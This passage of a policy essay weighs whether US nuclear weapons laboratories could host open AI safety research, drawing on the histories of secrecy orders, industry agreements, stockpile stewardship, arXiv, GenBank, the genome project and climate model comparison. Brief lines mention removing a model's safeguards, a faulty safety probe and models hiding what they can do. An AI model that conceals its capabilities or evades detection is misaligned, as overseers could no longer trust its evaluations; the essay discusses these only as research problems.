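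A later study found a similar pattern in peacetime. In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2024), Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar inventions that stayed public. The secret ones led to much less follow-on work, and the gap remained after the government lifted the orders, apparently because inventors had moved on to other things.

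Scientists also do worse when they lose access to other people's research. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues and journals on the other side. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that scientists who had relied most on leading foreign research became less productive. The war disrupted science in many other ways, but these scientists' productivity fell more than that of colleagues who had relied less on foreign work.

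None of these studies measured AI safety research, and they can't show how much harm secrecy prevented. They do suggest that delaying information does harm even when it eventually comes out. The harm could be greater in AI, where findings go out of date much sooner than a wartime radar patent did.

### When secrecy is worth the cost

The case for scientific secrecy is older than the Atomic Energy Act. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists led by Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these results showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Mark and Scher cite a history of classification that suggests the German program might have gone quite differently if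 its scientists had seen the American result.

This is only one example, and the German program had other problems. Still, it shows that a single unpublished measurement can matter and that scientists may choose secrecy without being ordered to. It also supports Warren's point that delay can be valuable even if other countries will eventually learn the secret.

Secrecy about AI could be more valuable than secrecy about bombs in one respect, because knowledge about AI can be easier to use. Someone who learns how to remove a model's safeguards may need only a copy of the model and a rented computer, while a country that learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs factories and nuclear material. But needing so little equipment also makes it easier for other researchers to discover the method, so the secret may not last.

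How long a secret is worth keeping depends partly on whether anyone can fix the problem. A bomb design stays dangerous, but companies can repair a faulty probe once they know about it.

Suppose that ten companies use a faulty probe, and that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of discovering the fault in any given month. If a laboratory warns all ten companies privately and publishes three months later, the chance that an attacker finds the fault before publication is

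1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

or 27 percent, and companies that act quickly will be safe sooner. If the laboratory classifies the report and warns only the three companies with cleared staff, the other seven will keep using the probe. After 14 months, the chance that an attacker has found the fault is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77 percent. A short period of secrecy protects the companies in this example, while a long one mostly protects the attacker.

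## What happened when the weapons laboratories sought civilian missions after the Cold War?

The weapons laboratories had civilian programs long before the Cold War ended. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for peaceful uses of atomic energy as well as weapons, so its laboratories also worked on energy and basic physics. Studies of how fallout travels and what radiation does to living cells later led to research on climate and genetics.

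Defense made up only about half of the Los Alamos budget in 1979 and 1980, 60 percent of Livermore's and 70 percent of Sandia's, according to *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*, a chapter of a 1993 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served Congress. After the oil crisis, President Carter had funded a great deal of research on solar power, conservation and other energy topics. Under President Reagan, military spending rose steeply and the laboratories abandoned some of these programs. Because energy funding shrank during the 1980s, weapons and Defense Department funding grew by more than the laboratories' total budgets did.

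The laboratories had therefore already done civilian research when the end of the Cold War put their main source of income in doubt.

### The end of testing and the turn to industry

In 1992 Congress passed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, which President George H. W. Bush signed and President Clinton later extended. By 1993 nobody at the laboratories was designing a new nuclear weapon. The laboratories together had more than 24,000 employees and a budget of $3.4 billion a year.

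According to the Office of Technology Assessment, money for weapons research and testing at the three laboratories fell by about 22 percent after inflation between 1988 and 1993. Spending on environmental cleanup and other nuclear work grew enough to make up the difference. The laboratories worried mainly about what would happen next.

George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, wanted to move Livermore's nuclear weapons work to Los Alamos and make Livermore a civilian laboratory for important technologies. An Energy Department task force wanted all three weapons laboratories to concentrate on nuclear defense and shrink if necessary. Many in Congress wanted the laboratories to help American companies compete with foreign ones, and this proposal received the funding.

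A 1989 law allowed laboratories run by contractors to sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies, under which scientists from both work on a project together. The company may pay the laboratory, but not the reverse. From 1991, Congress set aside part of the weapons research budget to cover the laboratories' share of the costs.

Companies responded with many more proposals than the Energy Department could fund. The administration and many members of Congress hoped eventually to spend between $500 million and $1 billion a year on these agreements across the department's laboratories, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Conversion* (1993), a summary of the full report. The office thought the demand justified support for the time being, but that the projects should eventually have to produce commercial technologies and measurable economic benefits.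 It argued that the best long-term reason to keep the laboratories was work that served the public and that private companies were unlikely to pay for.

AI safety research fits that description better than most of the industry projects did, but the office also described how hard such work was to sustain. Oak Ridge began looking for new public missions in the 1950s, when its nuclear work seemed to be running out. Its director, Alvin Weinberg, held seminars to find large national problems that suited the staff. The laboratory then tried desalination, civil defense, large-scale biology and environmental research.

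None of these brought in as much money as nuclear energy had, or as much freedom to decide how to spend it. By 1974 other agencies supplied 15 percent of Oak Ridge's funding, up from nothing in 1960, but the big programs had become collections of small projects. Other agencies were already responsible for some of the subjects, and when budgets tightened, much of the biology went back to the National Institutes of Health.

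### How Congress ended the industry money

The yearly figures come from *Technology Transfer* (2002), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress. The money in the table went to the weapons laboratories and weapons factories, while the agreements were at 12 Energy Department laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories.

| Fiscal year | Money set aside | Active agreements |
|---|---|---|
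| 1992 | $49 million | 194 |
| 1993 | $141 million | 426 |
| 1994 | $206 million | 762 |
| 1995 | $214 million | 1,088 |
| 1996 | $100 million | 1,111 |
| 1997 | $59 million | 960 |
| 1998 | $56 million | 838 |
| 1999 | $43 million | 841 |
| 2000 | $15 million | 800 |
| 2001 | $0 | 606 |

Even at its peak, the program was small. The $214 million equaled about 6 percent of the three laboratories' combined budget in 1993, and some of it went to the factories. A private group of business, labor and university leaders had wanted the laboratories to spend 10 percent of their budgets on joint projects, rising to 20 percent or more.

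In fiscal year 1996, Congress started phasing out the dedicated funding for agreements with companies and told laboratory program managers to use their regular research budgets for agreements that would significantly benefit their own programs. Most managers didn't replace the lost money. Active agreements at the weapons laboratories fell by more than 60 percent, and some companies left when they learned how much they would have to pay.

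Much of the cut was political. Republicans, who won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, preferred to encourage new technology through taxes, patents and antitrust law instead of direct funding (Congressional Research Service, 2000). Similar programs elsewhere in the government also lost money. The industry agreements might well have shrunk even if the weapons budget had never recovered.

The agreements had mixed results on the four tests. At first, Congress paid the laboratories' costs, while the companies mostly contributed their scientists' time. By 2001, the outside partners covered 76 percent of the total cost at the 12 laboratories. The laboratory and the company chose the questions together, usually without competing proposals or a rigorous outside review. They could keep the results from the public for up to five years, even when none of the work was classified. Congress could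 end the program, and a company or a laboratory manager could end a project.

The change in 1996 also shifted the surviving work toward weapons. Weapons program managers who had to pay for agreements from their own budgets had a strong reason to choose ones that helped with weapons. This may have been a sensible use of public money, but it meant helping American industry was no longer the main purpose.

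Neither side could prove that the program had worked or failed. The department often judged it by the number of agreements signed, which measured its popularity with companies but not how much they benefited. An AI safety program that counted only the models it had tested would have the same trouble defending its budget.

### The Galvin report

A task force led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, had already argued against the industry programs in February 1995. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), covered ten laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories. The task force found it "ironic" that the laboratories were searching so hard for new missions when they had important work to do in national security, energy, the environment and basic science. It thought they were too large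 for that work, and that new missions were not a realistic way to keep them the same size.

Galvin's group called it a "myth" that the laboratories could supply useful technology to a broad range of industries. The group found only a few cases in which a laboratory had technology that an industry badly needed and couldn't get elsewhere. Many companies worked with the laboratories partly because the government shared the cost. The group argued that developing a commercial product requires constant contact with customers, which the laboratories didn't have. Companies could supply knowledge of customers' needs, but only if they had a large say in which projects got money, and it is hard to give private companies that much control over public spending.

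This argument is convincing about commercial products, but most of it doesn't apply to AI safety. A method for detecting deceptive models doesn't need to sell, and the public has an interest in it even if no company does. The report's advice on environmental research is more of a problem. Galvin's group said the laboratories should expand that research only where they had an advantage over universities, companies and other agencies. Under the same rule, nuclear-misuse testing would easily qualify, but the probe study might not, because a university could do it with enough computer time.

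The report left room for unusual ideas by saying that laboratory directors should be able to start projects at the edge of their usual work. Once a project outgrew the director's limited discretionary money, it would have to find another sponsor or leave the laboratory, unless it was closely related to the department's missions. An AI safety group would face the same choice when its LDRD money ran out.

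The task force also recommended moving Livermore's direct work on the weapons stockpile to the other two weapons laboratories over about five years. Livermore would have kept some weapons expertise, along with its work on nonproliferation and intelligence. If the government had accepted this advice, Livermore would have had a strong reason to keep looking for civilian work.

### How stockpile stewardship secured the weapons budget

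The government instead decided that it needed all three laboratories for stockpile stewardship. Planning had begun in 1993, when Clinton wanted to extend the halt to nuclear testing without losing confidence in the weapons. Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programs, led a small team with two people from each weapons laboratory. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes the team's proposal that scientists learn enough about how a warhead works to find and fix problems without exploding one.

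The team recommended a large new project for each laboratory. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. Los Alamos would get a machine to X-ray mock warhead parts as they implode, and Sandia would get a center for making and studying tiny devices. Each laboratory would also get a powerful computer. The planners thought they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, which meant doubling the speed about every nine months.

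The team estimated that its plan would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing program had cost. Even $4 billion was almost 19 times the industry program's funding in its best year, though the estimate covered more than the three laboratories.

The plan also made the laboratories harder to close. On August 11, 1995, Clinton announced that the United States would support a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The announcement relied on assurances from the Secretary of Energy and the three laboratory directors that they could maintain the weapons without tests. Because Clinton needed the directors' support, he was in a poor position to take the weapons program away from any one of their laboratories.

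On September 25 Clinton said that the "continued vitality" of all three laboratories was essential, according to AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995). Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was at first inclined to accept the Galvin report's advice on Livermore, but changed her mind after finding that consolidation would save less than $50 million a year. She said in Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards* that keeping all three laboratories "is the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing." Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, thought the decision had more to do with politics than with science or defense.

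The laboratories had an obvious interest in the plan they helped write, and Reis is not a neutral witness. But the technical problem was real. Scientists knew little about how plutonium ages, for example, and only in 2006 did Livermore and Los Alamos estimate that most plutonium cores would last at least 85 years. The program's main purpose was to let the United States go without nuclear tests, and the country has not conducted one since 1992.

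Stewardship gave the laboratories much less reason to look for other work. Something similar had happened in the 1980s, when Congress urged them to work with industry but also gave them much more money for weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they concentrated on weapons and mostly neglected industry. In 1995, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Congress that national security was still the laboratory's core mission, and also listed major programs in energy, the environment and biology.

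As that list shows, the civilian programs didn't disappear, and Livermore continued to work on climate and the human genome, which had their own sponsors. The 1990s are therefore weak evidence that a weapons laboratory can't host civilian research, but some evidence that its managers may lose interest in expanding it once weapons money is plentiful. The large increase in weapons spending the administration requested for 2027 could have a similar effect.

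### More work for defense and intelligence agencies

As the industry money disappeared, the laboratories did more security work outside warhead design. Their spending on verifying arms control agreements rose from $87 million in 1988 to $173 million in 1993, not adjusted for inflation. The 1993 figure was about twice what they were spending on the industry agreements. By 1995 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board considered nonproliferation, verification and support for intelligence agencies a "major mission". This work drew on the same people and knowledge as the weapons program, so it was much easier to add than a partnership with an unfamiliar industry.

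The terrorist attacks of September 2001 created more demand for the laboratories' security work. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 let the new Department of Homeland Security use the national laboratories and listed several Energy Department activities for transfer to it, including research on detecting biological weapons and Livermore's program in advanced scientific computing. The transfer of the computing program shows how a research program can acquire a security sponsor without anyone at the laboratory asking for one. In 2010 the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies agreed to plan together for the laboratories' long-term security work.

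But the growth was uneven. In 1993 the Defense Department paid for about a tenth of the work at Los Alamos, or roughly $110 million. Nuclear Watch New Mexico recently estimated that all outside payers together provide $225 million there, which would mean no growth after inflation and a much smaller share of the budget. Sandia relied more on the Defense Department, which supplied almost a fifth of its money in 1993.

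An AI group looking for a sponsor would probably find these agencies easier to approach than a civilian one. The national-security agencies already have contracts and contacts with security clearances, and they have paid for work at the laboratories before, but they would also bring their own research questions.

### Why arXiv started at Los Alamos and left

One of the most successful civilian projects of the period began outside any plan for new missions. In August 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg spent a couple of afternoons at Los Alamos writing software that let physicists share drafts of their papers by email. In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), Ginsparg recalls that he meant it for one small field, which produced perhaps a hundred papers a year. The system became arXiv, the free online archive where physicists, mathematicians and AI researchers now post most of their new work.

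Physicists had long mailed out drafts, but usually only to selected colleagues and large laboratories. The archive gave everyone access at the same time. Los Alamos National Laboratory says Ginsparg expected about one submission every three days and was soon getting closer to three a day. It counts 2.8 million submissions over 34 years.

The archive could start at a weapons laboratory partly because it needed few resources. At first it ran on a computer at Ginsparg's desk. Los Alamos later provided a dedicated machine and a web address, as *Automating the Horae* (2016) recounts. Ginsparg also had time to work on it. In Physics World's *Web server celebrates a decade of hits*, he said the research environment at Los Alamos had been essential, and that he couldn't have started the archive as a university professor with many other duties.

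Ginsparg took the archive to Cornell University in 2001. Physicists had heard rumors that he left because Los Alamos hadn't supported him and the archive enough. He said that Los Alamos had been a good place to start, but that the project had matured and needed a more suitable permanent home. He also wanted information specialists to handle the routine work so he could return to physics, according to SpaceNews. Both accounts could be true, since a laboratory can give a researcher plenty of freedom and still have little interest in running a library for the world's physicists. Physics Today (2026) reported that the archive would leave Cornell and become an independent nonprofit in July 2026, seeking money and autonomy.

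The archive did well on the four tests. Los Alamos paid for the early work by employing Ginsparg and providing the machine. Ginsparg decided how the archive should work, and the physicists who used it chose what to write about. Anyone with an internet connection could read the papers. Los Alamos could have switched off its machine or given Ginsparg other work, but it would have struggled to end the project permanently, because another institution could have run the software and stored the papers.

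The archive was in a strong position because it could move so easily. The group with the probe could take its software and published results to a university, but it would lose access to the laboratory's computers and have to leave behind anything a reviewer had classified. The archive was also unusual because it distributed research without doing any, so a sponsor had no research questions to redirect.

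## How did the Human Genome Project grow out of radiation biology, and what made its data open?

When Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991, Los Alamos had already been running GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, for nine years. The Energy Department had also started what became the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Los Alamos and Livermore both worked on the project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and released its data unusually fast.

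### Why a nuclear agency studied heredity

The nuclear program has included biology almost from the start. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton began a biology project at the University of Chicago because experience with X-rays and radium had shown that radiation could harm workers. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and the HGP*, Congress later told the department's predecessors to study genetic mutations, especially those caused by radiation and the chemical by-products of energy production. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission spent more on genetics than anyone else, though this was a small part of its budget. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, overtook it in the following decades.

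The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were the most important group to study. In 1947 the National Academy of Sciences set up a commission, funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, to follow their health. The commission collected information but didn't treat anyone, which many survivors resented. Some leading geneticists predicted terrible effects on later generations, and female survivors reported that men wouldn't marry them for fear of deformed children. After three decades, researchers had found no significant increase in cancer, birth defects or genetic disease among the survivors' children.

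This was reassuring, but it didn't prove that radiation had caused no inherited mutations, because a small increase would be very hard to detect. James Neel, a geneticist who spent much of his career studying the survivors, estimated that about one letter in 100 million changes in each generation. A child would therefore have about

3,000,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 30

new mutations. Neel found no clear difference between the survivors' families and other Japanese families.

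Suppose radiation had raised the number of new mutations per child by a tenth, from 30 to 33. If the numbers otherwise varied only by chance, a scientist who could read the whole genome of every child and both parents might notice the difference with about 30 children in each group. But in the late 1980s the longest human sequence anyone had read was 67,000 letters, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of how the genome project shared its data. A scientist who checked only a stretch of that length would expect to find one new mutation in about 1,500 children, and would need more than a million children in each group to detect the same increase.

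### From Alta to a federal program

In December 1984 the Energy Department paid for a meeting in Alta, Utah, on whether new methods of analyzing DNA could find these mutations. Mortimer Mendelsohn of Livermore helped to arrange it, as Cook-Deegan (1989) recounts in *The Alta Summit, December 1984*. The participants concluded that the methods weren't good enough yet, but the meeting introduced geneticists to people who were inventing ways to map and read much longer pieces of DNA. Patrinos (1996), in *OHER Program Director Reflects on Genome Project Origins, Applications*, traces the genome project's origins to the meeting.

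Charles DeLisi had the idea for a federal genome program in October 1985, while reading a draft Office of Technology Assessment report on inherited mutations. DeLisi ran health and environmental research on the civilian science side of the Department of Energy. He and a colleague, David Smith, planned the project in a series of notes that December. Smith warned that biologists would call it technical drudgery and would rather have small groups choose their own questions. DeLisi answered that somebody would have to do the drudgery eventually, and that the choice was between spreading it over 30 years and finishing it in 10.

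Los Alamos sent DeLisi an enthusiastic memo just before Christmas and organized a workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986. Participants agreed that the first step should be a physical map of the chromosomes. To make one, scientists cut the DNA into pieces, copy each piece inside bacteria or yeast, and work out how the pieces overlap. They can then read the pieces one at a time and know where each belongs. In May, DeLisi proposed five or six years of mapping, along with work on faster sequencing machines and better software. If this succeeded, the department would sequence the whole genome.

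DeLisi moved about $5 million from his existing budget to start the work. Cook-Deegan points out in *The Human Genome Project* that the department and the White House budget office agreed on a multi-year budget in December 1986, almost two months before the department's scientific advisers first discussed costs. The advisers then recommended that the department lead the project. At least seven of the panel's 14 members had reservations but agreed because NIH seemed unwilling to act. Outside advice helped DeLisi defend the program but had little to do with the decision to start it.

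### The "unemployed bomb-makers"

Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico had a different reason to support the project. He wanted the two weapons laboratories in his state to have work that didn't depend on the Cold War. At a meeting on the future of the national laboratories in May 1987, he asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" Soon afterwards he backed a bill requiring the department to carry out a genome project.

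Many biologists distrusted this motive. The geneticist David Botstein called the initiative "DOE's program for unemployed bomb-makers." *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Botstein had also warned a scientific meeting in 1986, only half seriously, against "mindless big science", and that many in the audience agreed. Leroy Hood, who was developing automatic sequencing machines, supported the project but thought the laboratories' equipment was irrelevant unless they had people who could apply it to biology.

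DeLisi replied that the laboratories were supposed to work on national problems that needed their particular abilities. They were used to large multidisciplinary projects and had applied engineering to medicine before. Most universities would have struggled to accommodate large parts of the genome work. DeLisi acknowledged that this argument eventually became as important as the original one about mutations.

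Botstein was right that the department wanted work for its laboratories, but "unemployed" was an exaggeration during Reagan's military buildup. Hood's objection was more useful because it was about whether the laboratories could do the job. His objection would also apply to an AI safety program that a laboratory justified mainly by the size of its computers.

A narrow security problem can also lead to much broader research. DeLisi's office began with radiation damage and ended up funding a general tool for biology. Testing AI models for nuclear misuse could similarly lead to broader safety research, since testers may need to know whether a model is hiding what it can do. But DeLisi was spending civilian science money, without the limits that the December 2025 law puts on NNSA's AI money.

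### How NIH took the lead

NIH had been reluctant to start a genome project, but it didn't want the Energy Department to run one alone. Both agencies had dedicated genome budgets by fiscal year 1988. That year the National Research Council and the Office of Technology Assessment endorsed a national project, and the two agencies signed an agreement to coordinate their work. Their joint 1990 plan treated NIH as the lead agency and gave it about twice as much money as the Energy Department. In 1991 NIH had $87 million of the project's $135 million, according to *DOE's Genome Project Comes of Age*.

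The project's scientific plan also broadened. The department's early proposals had included little about other species or about genetic linkage maps, which show how often people inherit particular stretches of DNA together and help researchers find disease genes. The joint plan included better linkage maps and five other organisms, such as yeast and a small worm, on which scientists could practice before turning to the much larger human genome.

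### Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley

Los Alamos was an obvious choice for one of the department's genome centers. It had GenBank and a group skilled at copying DNA, and Domenici sat on the Senate committees that authorized and funded the department. Los Alamos mapped chromosome 16. Livermore had a similar group, which was mapping chromosome 19, so most people expected it to become a center too.

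Instead, in September 1987, the department chose Lawrence Berkeley, although department staff had initially rejected Berkeley's proposal. The new center received about $3 million for its first year without an approved proposal or a visit from reviewers. The department expected to recruit Charles Cantor, a leading expert on separating long pieces of DNA, to direct the center. Livermore kept its project but had to wait several years for center status.

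Cook-Deegan attributes this partly to Livermore's status as a weapons laboratory. Livermore answered to the national-security side of the department, so DeLisi's office had less control over it. Patent agreements and staff exchanges were harder to arrange because they came under a different contract, even though the University of California ran both laboratories. Berkeley also had the advantage of overlooking San Francisco Bay and being next to a famous university, while Livermore is on a dry, windy plain and was best known for the hydrogen bomb.

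The department passed over Livermore, a weapons laboratory with a working project, because it expected trouble managing and staffing a civilian center there. That decision did not require any suspicion that Livermore wanted to turn genetics to military use. An AI safety program could face the same problems, and probably worse ones, because it would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay well.

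By 1990 all three laboratories had genome centers, which worked mostly on mapping and new technology. Large-scale sequencing required something more like a factory, with many identical machines and a steady supply of DNA. In 1997 the department combined the three laboratories' efforts in the Joint Genome Institute and put its sequencing plant in Walnut Creek, a suburb between Berkeley and Livermore. Elbert Branscomb, who had worked on mapping at Livermore, became the institute's director.

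The merger made sense because small centers were falling behind. By 1999 the international project had concentrated its human sequencing in five large centers, including the new institute. The department may have put the plant outside Livermore's fence because of the problems that had counted against Livermore in 1987, since a civilian site is easier for visitors and new staff to enter. Or it may simply have needed a large building within reach of both laboratories. Either way, the weapons laboratories' scientists could contribute without sequencing on a weapons site.

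### How Los Alamos won GenBank

Biologists were publishing many DNA sequences by the late 1970s, but a printed sequence is of little use until someone enters it into a computer and compares it with others. NIH decided to pay for a central database and invited bids. Margaret Dayhoff, who had created a well-known atlas of protein sequences, submitted one. Walter Goad, a physicist at Los Alamos, submitted another with the computing company Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Goad's team won, and its contract began in 1982.

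The historian Bruno Strasser attributes Los Alamos's selection to host GenBank more to how the bidders would treat other people's data than to the laboratory's computers, which were some of the best in the world. In *The Experimenter's Museum* (2011), he describes GenBank's founding as a dispute over how to collect and distribute sequences, who should get credit for them, and whether anyone could own them.

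Dayhoff planned to take sequences from journals and from biologists who volunteered them, and to distribute the collection on paper. Goad promised online access and planned to work directly with journal editors, who he hoped would ask, and perhaps require, authors to send their sequences to the database. Both teams said the data would stay in the public domain. Maxson Jones and colleagues, drawing on Strasser's work, say that NIH preferred Goad's proposal for a combination of these reasons. Goad's plan suited molecular biologists, who earned credit by publishing papers, because the database would supplement the journals without replacing them.

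Strasser's explanation is persuasive, but the computers also mattered, since Goad could hardly have promised online access without them. Either way, a weapons laboratory won a civilian contract partly by offering easier access than its rival. It had good reason to, because NIH, the customer, wanted the data to circulate widely.

When NIH renewed the GenBank contract in 1987, Los Alamos kept the work, this time with a company called IntelliGenetics, whose network let biologists submit sequences directly. By 1992 at least 36 journals required authors to deposit their sequences in a database, much as Goad had hoped. NIH's National Library of Medicine took over GenBank in 1992. Like arXiv later, GenBank could leave Los Alamos without losing its contents or users.

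Openness still had limits. Neither bidder had proposed distributing unpublished sequences, and biologists commonly kept their data to themselves until they published a paper. The Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven, an open-science laboratory, kept some data private for up to four years after publication so that the scientists who produced it could use it first.

### The Bermuda Principles

In 1992 NIH and the Energy Department gave genome researchers six months to release their maps and sequences. Researchers could use that time to check the data, gain some scientific advantage from it and apply for patents. The rule was already strict by the standards of biology. In *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler of the University of California, Santa Cruz, recalls that successful investigators used to keep their data "as long as they could."

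Biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, had shared results before publication since the 1970s, partly so that laboratories wouldn't repeat each other's work. John Sulston in Cambridge, England, and Robert Waterston in St. Louis led the sequencing of the worm's genome. By 1995 they had a policy of putting even unfinished sequences online every day.

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that paid for Sulston's human sequencing, invited about 50 scientists and officials to a meeting in Bermuda. Sulston and Waterston proposed applying the worm biologists' policy to the human genome, and Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard. Large centers would automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters, preferably each day, and send finished sequences to the public databases immediately. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles.

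Supporters wanted the data released this quickly for several reasons. Centers could see what the others were working on and avoid sequencing the same region twice, and large centers would have no head start in using the data. Early release also made it harder to patent a gene whose function nobody understood, because an inventor can't normally patent something that is already public.

Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting because he opposed daily release. He favored open data and didn't want to patent sequences, but he argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working and its technician knew what to do. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a nonprofit sequencing institute, also warned against using results that nobody had properly reviewed.

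These were good objections, and supporters reasonably answered that centers would label the daily data as preliminary and hold finished sequences to a higher standard. In 1997 the group set that standard at no more than one error in 10,000 letters. AI safety researchers could separate early and final results in the same way, but a label wouldn't help if publishing the result at all were dangerous.

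Many centers never managed to release data daily. Shortly before the Bermuda meeting, Sulston's own center was releasing unfinished sequences weekly, and in 1997 some centers were still releasing theirs only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that the daily standard was partly an aspiration, and that releasing data well before publication mattered more.

The project could pressure centers that were slow to release data. The Wellcome Trust and NIH made rapid release a condition of their human sequencing grants. In 1997 the centers also agreed that each could reserve only about three times as much DNA for future sequencing as it had released in the previous year, so a center that had kept all its data private could reserve nothing. Branscomb later described the pressure as "punishment by public humiliation."

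### How far the Energy Department followed

Branscomb supported the principles, but the department's leaders were less enthusiastic. Ari Patrinos, who ran its biological research, doubted that nightly release was wise. The department never issued a formal policy. By the 1997 meeting, though, it was trying to make its researchers follow the strictest interpretation of the principles, and by 1998 it was complying. Patrinos later said that if the department had protested, NIH "could have very easily ignored us."

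In 1998 Patrinos and others at the department considered working with Celera Genomics, Venter's new company. Celera planned to sequence the genome faster than the public project, sell access to its database and release data every three months. The proposed collaboration collapsed after the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out about it.

Patrinos nevertheless helped enforce the principles abroad. The German research ministry let scientists keep their data private for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 Patrinos and Francis Collins, who led the genome program at NIH, warned the ministry that Germany would not really be taking part in the project if it kept these restrictions. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its human sequencing centers from them. In Japan, officials kept their formal policy but let the leading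 sequencing scientist follow the principles.

### Where the openness came from

The results of the four tests are mostly favorable. The Energy Department funded the groups at Los Alamos and Livermore, but it was a minor partner in the project overall. Maxson Jones and colleagues calculate that NIH and the Wellcome Trust together funded 90 percent of the human sequencing. The project could therefore have continued without the department, although the laboratories' genome groups probably couldn't have.

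DeLisi's office chose the original question, and outside scientists and NIH then broadened it. Anyone with an internet connection could read the results. Congress or the department could have ended the laboratories' part of the work but could not have withdrawn the data, because databases in the United States, Europe and Japan copied one another's sequences every day.

The weapons laboratories deserve some credit for this openness. Goad's team offered online access when its rival didn't, and the department had agreed to the six-month rule before anyone proposed daily release. But two worm biologists proposed the move from six months to one day, and it succeeded because the largest funders supported it. The department had doubts about nightly release and was interested in Celera, which suggests that it would have accepted a slower schedule if it had been in charge.

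Weapons work is unlikely to have been the reason for those doubts, because Germany's civilian research ministry resisted early release more strongly than the Energy Department did. The ministry wanted to help German companies. Civilian sponsors can have their own reasons to withhold results, and an AI safety program that relied on AI companies for money or models could face the same commercial pressure.

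The genome project is weaker evidence about classification. The arguments were over patents, scientific credit and data quality. Human DNA sequences were of little use for designing nuclear weapons, so officials had much less reason to keep them secret than they might have with some AI research.

NIH and the Wellcome Trust could require fast data release because they paid for most of the work and could have continued without the Energy Department. A civilian agency that paid for a tenth of an AI safety program at Livermore would have much less influence over NNSA. It could make publication a condition of its own grant, but if NNSA refused, the agency might have to take its money elsewhere and leave the rest of the program to NNSA.

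## Has climate model comparison at Livermore stayed independent?

Livermore has run another open civilian program, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), since 1989, and this one has stayed on the site. It helps the world's climate modelers run the same experiments and compare the results. Its scientists have faced serious political pressure, but there is little sign that any of it came from the weapons work.

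### How model comparison works

A climate model divides the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Modelers have to approximate clouds and other features too small for the boxes to capture, and each group does this differently. When two models disagree, the cause could be these approximations or just different inputs.

The organizers of a comparison project write a protocol that sets the same inputs and simulation period for every model and lists the quantities to save. Each group runs its own model and deposits the output in a common format, with the same names, units and file layout, so anyone can analyze all the models in the same way.

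The first such project at Livermore, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, began in 1990. In a full climate model, the atmosphere and the ocean affect each other, so it is hard to tell which part of the model caused an error. For example, if a model makes too few clouds, too much sunlight warms the sea, which then changes the wind and rain. The project therefore gave every group the same sea temperatures and sea ice, as observed from 1979 onward. If a model still produced too much rain, the fault was in its atmosphere or its land surface.

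Suppose that the real rainfall in three regions of equal size averages 6, 3 and 1 millimeters a day. Model A gives 8, 3 and 1, and Model B gives 5, 4 and 2. A common measure of error is

E = √[((m₁ − o₁)² + (m₂ − o₂)² + (m₃ − o₃)²) / 3]

where *m* is a model's value for a region and *o* is the observed one. Model A's error is 1.15 and Model B's is 1.0, so B looks slightly better. But A is exactly right in two regions, and its developers know where to look for the fault. The average of the two models is 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5, with an error of only 0.5, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Averaging wouldn't help if both models were wrong in the same direction.

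Livermore leads the development of the Energy Department's own climate model, E3SM, and also helps compare it with other models. A laboratory in that position could favor its own model through its choice of measure if it published only the scores. When the models' output is also public, rival modelers can try a different measure.

### Which decisions Livermore makes

An experiment with fixed sea temperatures can't predict climate change, because future ocean temperature is one of the things it would have to predict. In 1995 the World Climate Research Programme, an international body, organized the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) for models that simulate the ocean and atmosphere together. In one standard experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent a year, doubling after about 70 years. Modeling groups then compare how much their models have warmed.

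CMIP starts a new round about every seven years (Harvey, 2026, *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on the results.

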